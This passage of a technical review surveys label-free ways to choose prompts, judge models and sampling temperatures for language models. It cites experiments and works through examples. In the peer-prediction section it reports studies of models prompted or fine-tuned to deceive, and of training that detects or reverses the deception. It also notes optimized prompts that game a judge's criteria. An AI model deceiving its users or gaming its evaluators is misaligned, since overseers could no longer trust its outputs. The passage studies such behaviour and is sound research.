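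Two other experiments help explain why entropy of the answers is a better guide than entropy of the prompt. *Prompting the Unknown* (2024) removed sentences from reading-comprehension passages. As the passages lost information, accuracy fell and the entropy of the answers rose. This supports using answer entropy, although rewording a prompt usually removes no information. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a mathematics model's entropy on the text of each problem with its accuracy over 64 attempts, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.07. This is indirect evidence against using perplexity, because it compared problems rather than templates.

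### Zero-Label Prompt Selection

Liao, Zheng and Yang (2022), in *Zero-Label Prompt Selection*, combine the prompts' outputs into one pseudo-label per question, then choose the prompt that matches these pseudo-labels most often. Before combining the outputs, they measure the model's confidence under each prompt by the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers, use a clustering algorithm to divide the prompts into a high-confidence group and a low-confidence group, and discard the low-confidence group.

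They tried three ways of combining the outputs: a majority vote, the average probability of each answer, and the average log probability of each answer. Suppose three prompts give "yes" probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.02. The majority vote gives "yes", and so does the average probability, which is 0.507. The average log probability gives "no", because it heavily penalizes an answer that any one prompt makes very improbable.

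Averaging logarithms worked best. Liao and colleagues tested it on T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as prompts. Average accuracy over 11 new tasks rose from 60.7% for the average prompt to 63.5% for the chosen prompt. A majority vote reached 63.0%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on having probabilities. Skipping the confidence filter also lowered accuracy to 63.0%, though Yang and colleagues found that the filter made no significant difference in their tests.

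Liao and colleagues list nine prompts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The method chose the most accurate, at 86.3%, but only by a very narrow margin. The percentages are consistent with a set of 277 questions, on which that prompt would have matched 263 pseudo-labels and two others 262. A change of two pseudo-labels could therefore have led the method to choose one of those two, which were both four points less accurate. The two prompts that matched the fewest pseudo-labels were also the least accurate, at 73.3% and 75.8%, well behind the rest. On this evidence, the method is better at finding prompts to discard than at choosing among those that remain.

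The same list includes each prompt's accuracy on a small labelled set, where five of the nine tied for first place. Those five ranged from 73.3% to 86.3% on the full test. (Liao and colleagues describe the set as 16 examples, but the percentages are multiples of 1/33, so it was probably larger.)

The pseudo-labels are only as good as the prompts that produce them. To test this, Liao and colleagues replaced part of the pool with prompts that they had selected for low accuracy:

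| Share of bad prompts | Chosen prompt | Average prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 62.1% | 58.5% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 59.0% | 54.9% | 4.1 |
| 80% | 51.5% | 50.9% | 0.5 |

As the share of bad prompts rises, the gain grows at first, because a random pick becomes worse while the combined answer stays good. When four in five prompts are bad, they dominate the pseudo-labels and almost all the gain disappears. The method gives equal weight to every prompt that passes the filter, whereas truth inference would weight prompts by their estimated reliability. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) goes further and trains the model on the majority answer over several rewordings, which has the risks of consensus training described earlier.

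### Correcting for a preferred answer

A template can bias the model towards yes and still let it distinguish the inputs. Suppose the probabilities of yes for four inputs are 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. The model answers yes to all four, but with less confidence on the last two.

Yang and colleagues correct for this with a method they call calibration by marginalization. It divides each answer's probability by the average probability of that answer under the same template:

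$$\text{adjusted score}(y \mid x, t) = \frac{p(y \mid x, t)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x_i, t)}.$$

In the example, the average is 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no. The first two inputs score 0.9/0.8 ≈ 1.13 for yes and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for no, so they remain yes. The last two score 0.7/0.8 ≈ 0.88 for yes and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for no, so they become no. On a yes/no task, dividing by the averages is equivalent to moving the threshold for a yes from 0.5 to the template's average probability of yes. It needs no extra runs of the model because the selection step has already computed the probabilities.

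The correction improved more than half of the prompts on all 13 datasets. Two older corrections, which estimate a template's bias from empty or meaningless inputs such as "N/A", made prompt selection worse. With the new correction, mutual information reached 96.85% of the F1 of the oracle, which also used the correction. Users have to apply it both when they select the prompt and when they read off the answers, because applying it only during selection made the choice of prompt worse.

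Despite its name, the method doesn't make the probabilities match the model's accuracy. It also assumes that a preference for one answer is a mistake. If the right answer were yes for all four inputs in the example, the correction would make two of the model's four right answers wrong.

### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

GPT-3 and most of the models Yang and colleagues tested are base models, trained only to predict text. Developers train most current models further to follow instructions, often by rewarding responses that people or automatic checks prefer. Recent experiments on these models tested calibration rather than prompt selection, but calibration is the reason to expect probability scores to work.

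*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. It then checked whether the share of responses giving the most common answer matched how often that answer was right. Almost all base models, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

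They attribute this to how the models are trained. Ordinary text prediction penalizes a model for being 70% confident when it is right only 60% of the time, so training tends to remove such errors. Training on rewards or preferences has no such penalty. A comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model fits this explanation. The base model and a version fine-tuned only to imitate good responses were much better calibrated than a version also trained to prefer some responses over others.

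But imitation alone may sometimes be enough to cause the problem. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares the base model Pythia with Dolly, a version of Pythia fine-tuned on examples of followed instructions. At about 7 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model was more confident without being correspondingly more accurate. Average entropy fell from 1.32 to 0.92, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

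Overconfidence removes information, though it doesn't necessarily ruin a ranking. If it raised every template's confidence by the same amount, the best template could still come first. But suppose every template produces probabilities of 0.999 or 0.001. The average entropy is then about 0.01 bits for all of them, so mutual information depends almost entirely on how evenly the answers are split. We can still use it to reject a template that always produces the same answer, but not to distinguish an accurate template from one like E.

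Reasoning before the answer can also make a model's output probabilities a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models, including GPT-4o, more than 15,000 exam questions, once with a prompt for the letter alone and once with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning first. Reasoning raised the probability of the chosen letter for every model, and raised it more when the letter was wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.11 to 0.28. For GPT-4o, the gap shrank slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11, but it grew for all seven models on the questions where both prompts led to the same answer.

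An entropy score would therefore favour the reasoning prompt whether or not reasoning helped. Reasoning usually helped in this experiment, so the choice would often have been right. But on subjects such as history and moral disputes, where reasoning made little difference to accuracy or lowered it, the models still became more confident in their wrong answers.

The model gives its final probability after one particular chain of reasoning, so that probability can understate its uncertainty about the question. In the opening example, 31 of 50 runs with the prompt ended in yes. Suppose each run gave its final answer a probability of 0.99. The entropy would be 0.08 bits for a single run but 0.96 bits for the answers across all 50 runs. The second figure is a better measure of the model's uncertainty, but it can overstate it. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason about school mathematics,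 the most common answer was almost always right, even when it had only a weak lead. It is therefore safer to compare reasoning prompts only with each other.

### When the probabilities are hidden

Users of commercial models often can't see the probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

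The usual workaround is to ask each question several times and use the fraction of responses that give each answer as its probability, as *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) does for multiple-choice questions. For free-text answers, *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups the responses by meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups.

Entropy estimates from small samples are too low on average, just as agreement estimates are too high. If yes and no are equally probable, the true entropy is 1 bit, but the average estimate from five samples is 0.83 bits. With only one sample per input, the estimate is always zero, so mutual information becomes the same as global entropy. Using the same number of samples for every template reduces the bias's effect on the ranking but doesn't eliminate it, because the size of the bias depends on the answer probabilities. The compute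 required also rises quickly. Taking ten samples for each of 500 inputs with twenty templates requires 100,000 runs, each with its own reasoning.

Global entropy and the majority-vote version of Zero-Label Prompt Selection take less compute because they need only one answer per template and question. They are the natural methods to try first with a hosted reasoning model.

### Confident errors, rare answers and weak prompts

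Even good probabilities can't reveal an error that the model makes confidently. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares the entropy of a model's predictions in programs that passed their tests and in programs that failed. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and many failing programs had low entropy throughout. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect their calibration result for base models to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where the training text may favour the wrong answer.

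Selecting the template with the highest mutual information can also fail when one answer is rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 shell-command sequences are malicious. If the model is certain and correct about every sequence under one template, it flags 5, and the mutual information is the entropy of a 5/95 split, or 0.29 bits. If it is equally certain under a second template but flags 50, the mutual information is 1 bit. The second template therefore scores higher, even though at least 45 of its flags are false alarms and its accuracy is at most 55%. Selecting by global entropy has the same problem, and calibration by marginalization can cause it by pushing the answers towards an even split. A user who knows that malicious sequences are rare should reject the second template whatever its score.

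The comparison by Yang and colleagues provides little evidence about this danger, because they left out highly imbalanced datasets. They reasonably wanted to avoid giving a high score to a rule that picks prompts which always give the most common answer. In the 13 datasets that remained, no answer accounted for more than 60% of the items. They also left out datasets on which every prompt did worse than guessing. Both exclusions require labels, so someone with a new unlabelled task can't check whether it resembles the tasks on which the rules succeeded.

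Every selection rule picks a prompt, even if all the prompts are weak. On the word-sense task, the best GPT-3 template reached only 54% accuracy, but choosing by mutual information would still have selected a template. A high mutual information score doesn't rule out this problem, because a model can give confident and varied answers that are no more accurate than chance. Sorensen and colleagues therefore advise against using the method unless one already has some idea of what score indicates adequate accuracy on that kind of task.

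## Choosing by having models judge the outputs

Scores built from answer probabilities work best for short answers from a known set, and they are unavailable when a hosted model doesn't return its probabilities. A judge model avoids both problems. It reads the outputs of two prompts for the same question and picks the better output, so it can compare essays as well as yes/no answers. This works only if the judge can recognize a better answer without already having the right one. There is good evidence that judges can do this when the candidates differ a lot, but much weaker evidence when the candidates come from two decent prompts on the same strong model.

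### Keeping the winner of each comparison

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, use a judge to improve prompts as well as choose between them. Their method, SPO, starts with a plain instruction to think step by step and three questions without answers. It then repeats a short loop:

1. A model reads the current best prompt and its outputs, and writes a new prompt.
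2. The answering model runs the new prompt on the questions.
3. A judge compares the two sets of outputs four times in random order, because judges tend to favour whichever set comes first.
4. If the new outputs win, the new prompt replaces the old one.

Xiang and colleagues tested SPO on five benchmarks, covering graduate science, mathematics, false political claims, ambiguous pronouns and navigation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, and GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and judged the answers. SPO's average score was 66.9, compared with 63.8 for the starting prompt, 65.0 for the best standard prompt and 66.6 for the best of five optimizers that use labels. Ten rounds of SPO cost about 15 cents per dataset.

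The loop uses no labels, but Xiang and colleagues chose three questions after comparing accuracy with different numbers of questions on one of the five benchmarks. Three is also a very small sample. Suppose prompt A is right and prompt B wrong on 15% of questions, and the reverse is true on 5%, so A is ten points more accurate. Only one prompt is right on 20% of questions, so the chance that three random questions include none of these is $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$. In about half of such comparisons, the outputs don't differ in correctness, and the judge must choose by reasoning or style.

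SPO did less well when another team, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), tested it on 16 reasoning tasks with Llama 3.3 70B in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*. It raised accuracy on a geometry task from 43% to 65%, but on at least eight of the tasks its prompt gave lower accuracy than the bare question, usually by less than two points.

### Spending comparisons where the result is uncertain

SPO discards a prompt after one lost comparison. Wu and colleagues' own method, the Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO), keeps a pool of 20 prompts and a record of all their results. Comparing every pair would take 190 comparisons per question, so PDO treats the choice as a dueling bandit problem. In such a problem, one repeatedly picks two options, learns only which wins, and tries to find the best in as few rounds as possible.

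PDO ranks prompts by their Copeland score, the number of other prompts that each beats more than half the time. The true win rates are unknown, so PDO uses Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible win rate for each pair based on the results so far. If one prompt has beaten another 6 times out of 10, the draw is above one half 73% of the time, compared with about 98% if it has won 60 times out of 100. The draws vary more for pairs with few comparisons, so PDO keeps testing those pairs.

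Each round uses two sets of draws. PDO picks the prompt that beats the most others in the first set, considering only prompts that could still have the highest Copeland score. Its opponent is the prompt with the best chance of beating it in the second set, excluding prompts it has already clearly beaten. The judge compares the two on 25 questions. After rounds 10 and 20 of 30, PDO replaces the ten worst prompts with ten rewrites of the top three.

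PDO was more accurate than SPO and three standard baselines on 13 of the 16 tasks. On a task about identifying who is lying, its accuracy was 94%, compared with 86% for the next best method. PDO chose prompts without labels, but Wu and colleagues had chosen tasks where they knew the prompt's wording affected accuracy.

How well PDO worked depended on the judge. Wu and colleagues measured how often the judge picked the right answer when two prompts gave different ones:

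| Judge | Geometry | Tracking seven objects | Who is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 98% | 99% |

On the geometry task, where Llama did little better than guessing, the prompt PDO chose was 59.8% accurate. The prompt chosen from the same pool by accuracy on labelled questions was 71.2% accurate. On most of the other tasks, choosing without labels lowered accuracy by less than four points.

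We can see why a weak judge does so much damage by going back to prompts A and B. Suppose the judge picks at random when both prompts are right or both are wrong, which happens on 80% of questions. If it picks the right answer 89% of the time on the rest, A wins

$$0.40 + 0.15 \times 0.89 + 0.05 \times 0.11 = 53.9\%$$

of all comparisons. If it picks the right answer only 59% of the time, A wins 50.9%. At the usual 95% level, it takes about 630 comparisons to distinguish 53.9% from an even split, and about 12,000 to distinguish 50.9%. PDO makes 750 in total, spread over many pairs.

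The real judge does somewhat better than this because it compares the reasoning when two answers are the same. Wu and colleagues found that in these cases its preferences moderately favoured the more accurate prompt. Giving these comparisons less weight often led to steadier progress on tasks where they were noisy.

Another risk is circularity. On open-ended search questions, the same Llama model chose the prompts and graded the final answers from 1 to 5, so PDO might only have found prompts that suited Llama's biases. Wu and colleagues had four judges from other model families regrade a sample of the answers. PDO beat SPO under all four, by 0.09 to 0.20 points, compared with 0.18 under Llama. Llama's biases therefore don't explain the whole gain, though all five judges could share a bias unrelated to accuracy.

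### Turning noisy wins into a ranking

Pairwise wins don't always produce a clear order. Suppose a judge compares three prompts on ten questions per pair:

| Prompt | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| B | 3 | – | 7 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 3 | – | 9 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so all three have a Copeland score of 1. The Bradley-Terry model resolves this by giving each prompt a strength $\gamma$, so that prompt $i$ beats prompt $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. To find the strengths, set them all to 1 and repeatedly apply

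$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{\text{total wins of } i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. The first pass gives A a strength of $11/(10/2 + 10/2) = 1.1$, B 1.0 and C 0.9. Further passes settle at a ratio of about 1.14 to 1 to 0.87. A comes first, but the model gives it only a 53% chance of beating B, and the order would change if a single one of A's wins over B had gone the other way.

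When all pairs have the same number of comparisons, as here, the model gives the same order as counting wins. It is more useful when some prompts have never been compared with each other. In *UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each new prompt is a rewrite of an earlier one, and the judge compares it only with that parent, on five questions and in both orders. A tree search decides which prompt to rewrite next, favouring branches that have done well or have seldom been tried.

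The Bradley-Terry model compares prompts along a branch of the tree by multiplying the odds at each step. If a rewrite beats its parent 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If a second rewrite beats the first 70% of the time, the odds are 2.33 to 1. The model then predicts that the second rewrite beats the original prompt with odds of 3.5 to 1, or 78% of the time.

Five questions give a very rough estimate of each step, so UPA subtracts half a standard deviation from each prompt's score. For example, a rewrite that wins three of five comparisons has an estimated gain of 0.33 in log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.82. Its score is −0.08, slightly below the original's score of zero, so three wins out of five don't count as an improvement. After 100 rounds of search, UPA compares every pair of the five highest-scoring prompts on ten questions and picks the prompt with the highest Bradley-Terry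 strength. Picking the prompt with the best record against its parent instead lowered the average score from 69.3 to 64.7.

Peng and colleagues used the same five benchmarks as Xiang and colleagues. They then gave the finished prompts to GPT-5:

| Method | Uses labels | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | no | 61.6 | 90.0 |
| "Think step by step" | no | 63.8 | 90.7 |
| SPO | no | 66.3 | 90.4 |
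| OPRO, an optimizer | yes | 66.6 | 90.8 |
| PDO | no | 67.5 | 90.7 |
| UPA | no | 69.3 | 91.4 |

With GPT-4o-mini, UPA gained 5.5 points over a plain instruction to think step by step, but with GPT-5 it gained only 0.7, and SPO and PDO gained nothing. The spread between runs suggests that these averages can vary by about half a point by chance. Prompts written specifically for GPT-5 might have helped more, but these benchmarks left little room for improvement.

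Optimizing against a judge can also produce prompts that meet the judge's criteria without serving the purpose of those criteria. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) used GPT-5 as the judge, and a separate model flagged 37% of the resulting prompts for this kind of gaming, compared with 86% for the rival optimizer TextGrad. *PrefPO* also reports good results without labelled training examples, but its method picks the final prompt using a labelled validation set where the task has one. Those results therefore show that a judge can help to write good prompts, but they don't show that it can choose among them.

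### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

A weak judge may be unable to tell which answer is right but still able to tell whether one answer makes another more likely. Peer prediction uses this weaker ability. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have a model that they call the expert, which can be small, estimate the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert sees receives the score

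$$\ln P(\text{other answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \ln P(\text{other answer}),$$

averaged over the other participants.

This differs from counting agreement because matching a rare answer scores higher than matching a common one. Suppose the expert assigns a 10% probability to another prompt calling a sequence of shell commands malicious. A "malicious" verdict from the prompt being scored raises that probability to 50%, and a "safe" verdict lowers it to 5%. Matching a "malicious" verdict then scores $\ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61$, matching a "safe" verdict scores $\ln(0.95/0.9) = 0.05$, and answering "safe" when the other prompt answers "malicious" scores −0.69. A prompt that always matches averages 0.21, while one that always answers "safe" averages −0.02 despite matching 90% of the time.

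Qiu and colleagues build on a theorem about participants who try to maximize their scores. If all participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how the answers are related, no participant can raise their score by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable set of strategies gives higher scores than honesty. They extend the result approximately to large groups with differing beliefs. Neither result covers collusion, and the score is no better than plain agreement at revealing a misconception that all the participants share.

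In the main test of whether the scores reflect quality, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered questions from 85 domains, with the much weaker Mistral 7B as the expert. The larger models received higher average scores, and scores were higher in domains where the models were more accurate. But the three models differed greatly in strength, so this result is little evidence of whether the scores can rank prompts that are only a few points apart.

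In another experiment, closer to choosing a prompt, Qiu and colleagues gave copies of one model either an honest or a deceptive prompt and tested whether the scores distinguished the honest copies from the deceptive ones. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

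They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even with an expert of only 135 million parameters. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The evidence is therefore stronger for using the method to reject deceptive candidates than for using it to improve on honest ones. The method is also practical for users of hosted models, because it needs probabilities only from the expert, which can be a small open model.

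### When judges are right and when they fail together

Models can also grade each other directly. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models rated one another's answers from 1 to 10, with names hidden and the order shuffled. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a model's average rating from its peers correlated with its accuracy at 0.904, compared with 0.538 for its rating of its own answers. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 12 models. The 95% intervals are about 0.69 to 0.97 for peer ratings and −0.05 to 0.85 for self-ratings. On school mathematics, the correlation for peer ratings was 0.873.

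These results support using other models as judges and ignoring a model's rating of itself. The ratings were also biased, as most models rated their own answers higher than other models did, and some judges were much stricter than others. With a fixed order, the answer in the first position scored 0.39 points higher than it did after shuffling, but the same model's answer always came first, so position may not be the only cause.

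It is easier to rank 12 different models over hundreds of questions than to compare two prompts on a few. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 graded the work of 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The judges' rankings of the models had a rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual pieces of writing had an average correlation of only 0.72. SPO compares outputs on three questions and UPA on five to ten, so both depend on the less reliable judgments of individual outputs.

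The judges also tended to agree less about better models. Across the 32 models, the rank correlation between quality, measured by the same judges' average score, and agreement was −0.513. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest quality score but ranked 30th for agreement. Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning was an exception to the trend, ranking last for both quality and agreement. Song and colleagues suggest that the judges rely on surface features such as formatting and confident tone, which are enough to identify bad writing but not to separate good pieces. A simpler explanation for part of the effect could be that a strong model's outputs are all similarly good, so the same amount of noise in the scores produces a lower correlation.

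Agreement between judges can also hide a shared mistake. In one task, a model wrote an investment pitch for a company offering for-profit school tutoring in China, a business that government policy had banned in 2021. Claude and Gemini gave the pitch 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10, praising its format and revenue projections. When Song and colleagues made the judges recall relevant facts before grading, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9. The judges missed a fact they had access to, so asking for relevant knowledge first may help. It can't correct a misconception shared by the judge and the candidate, though, and the shared wrong answers described earlier suggest such misconceptions are common.

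A judge's verdict can change depending on what it sees besides the answer it is rating. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges rate identical answers with and without the replies of other participants that had discussed the question. Seeing those replies raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. This is a reason not to show a judge how the other candidates voted. However, a pairwise judge has to see one rival output, and the experiment did not test how much that affects its verdict.

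The judges also scored answers already known to be correct. Without the reference answer, they gave these answers a 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when they could see it. Published results for judges that can see the right answer therefore overstate how well judges will do on a task without an answer key.

### People revising prompts without labels

Human judges can go wrong too. Only 9 of the 20 people in the study by He and colleagues ended up with better labels. The participants used a spreadsheet tool to have a model label the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. They wrote a prompt, looked at the labels it produced, revised the prompt and ran it again. Some also saw the model's explanations. At the end, they labelled tweets by hand, and He and colleagues used these labels to measure the accuracy of every version of the prompt.

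Accuracy was therefore measured against each person's own opinion, so the 11 whose accuracy had not risen after four or more rounds had failed by their own standards. Many finished with a worse prompt than they started with. Looking at more tweets in each round sometimes helped. DSPy, an automatic optimizer, could not reliably improve the prompts either when it had only the few labels participants had checked along the way. He and colleagues recommend labelling at least a small set of examples by hand before starting to revise a prompt.

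## Choosing a temperature and a voting rule

After choosing a prompt, we must also choose a temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and decide whether to combine several answers by a vote. A label-free rule can set the temperature well, although it only slightly outperforms an ordinary default. Deciding whether to vote is harder, because a vote picks the model's most common answer, and the samples alone can't show whether that answer is right.

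### From next-token probabilities to an answer

A model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The temperature $T$ is a number that divides the logits before the software converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. This is the same as raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. For three tokens with original probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%:

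| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Always taking the top token is called greedy decoding, or temperature 0. It may not produce the model's most probable final answer, because the model might reach that answer through hundreds of differently worded derivations, each improbable.

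*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, which replaces greedy decoding with a majority vote over the final answers of many samples drawn at a temperature above zero. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised accuracy on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model.

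### What a vote converges to

Suppose a model answers a question with 12 in 50% of its samples, 15 in 30% and 20 in 20%. The table shows how often a vote returns each answer, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | Vote returns 12 | Vote returns 15 | Vote returns 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

If a model answers 12 in 50% of its samples and 15 in 30%, voting over 100 samples raises accuracy from 50% to 99% when the right answer is 12. When the right answer is 15, the same vote lowers accuracy from 30% to 1%.

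The number of samples needed depends on the gap between the two most common answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if the gap is $\gamma$ and there are $m$ possible answers, a vote over $K$ samples returns the most common one with probability at least $1-(m-1)e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$. The bound is conservative, guaranteeing only 73% for 100 samples in the example. Under this bound, halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee.

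Over a set of questions, accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is right. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call this share the modal ceiling. They analysed 256 answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45% by about 64 samples, and further samples changed it little. At least one of the 256 answers was right on 88% of the problems, but the right answer had an outright majority on only 20%. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, with its errors scattered over many answers.

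Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared a vote over 64 samples with a single random sample on 198 graduate-level science questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%. This can happen because the gains on some questions can be larger than the losses on others. If 10% of a model's samples are right on a question, voting can lower its accuracy there by at most 10 points, but if 40% are right, voting can raise it by up to 60. Voting is still the better choice in this case for someone who cares about total accuracy.

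It would be better to vote only on the questions where voting helps. Bahuguna tried drawing eight samples, stopping if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voting over 64. This took only about 40 samples per question on average, but accuracy was 36.8%, practically the same as voting on every question. Early agreement therefore saved computation but did not identify the questions on which the vote was wrong.

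### Plain votes and weighted votes

A natural refinement is to give confident samples more weight. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven weighting methods, using signals such as token probabilities and the length of the answer, with eight open models on five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote over eight samples. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and in the rest the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. (Weighting votes by the estimated reliability of *different* models is another matter, since their accuracies can differ much more.)

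One of the signals changed direction for Qwen3-8B. A higher probability on the answer predicted a right answer with reasoning turned off and a wrong one with reasoning turned on. Without labels, a user wouldn't know which way to apply the weights, so a plain vote is the safer choice, though Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples.

Althoubi also used the switch to measure how reasoning affects voting. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match, which makes a wrong consensus more likely. But the model was also wrong less often. On one set of mathematics problems, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reasoned and for models that didn't. The gain was 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to begin with.

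*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) argues that repeated sampling has become wasteful for strong models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.6% on competition mathematics with 15 samples, at about 15 times the cost. By the same arithmetic, that gain of only 1.6 points removes four fifths of the errors, which might justify the cost if errors have serious consequences. Loo had another model pick the most consistent answer rather than counting votes, so the result is only indirect evidence about plain voting.

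### The entropy turning point

The best temperature for voting has to be high enough for the samples to differ and low enough for them to make sense. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, find it without labels from the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Their rule, called TURN, works as follows:

1. Pick some questions at random and generate an answer to each at temperatures of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
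2. At each temperature, calculate the entropy at every token and average it over all the answers.
3. Take the logarithm of these averages and find the lowest temperature at which the curve starts to bend upwards.
4. Use that temperature for voting. If a checker will pick out the best sample instead, add 0.1.

With evenly spaced temperatures, the third step amounts to finding where the entropy's growth factor starts to increase. Here is an invented example:

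| Temperature | Average entropy | Growth since previous temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | × 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | × 1.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | × 1.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | × 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | × 2.00 |

The growth factor falls until 0.7 and rises after it, so the rule chooses 0.7.

Some of this rise in entropy would occur even if the text stayed just as good, because raising the temperature flattens the probabilities by definition. To control for this, Du and colleagues took text that the model had produced by greedy decoding, fed it back in unchanged, and calculated the entropy at each token under higher temperatures. The entropy of this fixed text stayed low at temperatures where the entropy of freshly sampled text rose sharply. Most of the rise must therefore come from the sampled text itself, which has drifted into passages where the model can no longer predict the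 next token with confidence.

They explain why this happens so suddenly with a simulation in which 10 sensible tokens compete with 30,000 nonsensical ones, whose logits are about 10 lower. If we simplify further by giving all the sensible tokens the same logit, the model picks a nonsensical token about once in 160,000 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, once in 530 at 0.7 and once in 8 at 1. In the simulation, each nonsensical token also makes another more likely.

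Du and colleagues tested the rule on 13 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters for each of two tasks, with 128 samples per question. They found the best temperatures by trying a range and checking the results against known answers. On 200 competition mathematics problems with majority voting, accuracy at the chosen temperature was within two points of the best for 12 of the 13 models, and the average loss was 0.3 points. On 100 short programming problems, where unit tests picked out any correct program, accuracy was within two points of the best for 11 models, and the average loss was 0.6 points.

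These are small losses, but a fixed temperature did almost as well:

| Temperature | Average loss, mathematics | Average loss, programming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| TURN | 0.3 | 0.5 |

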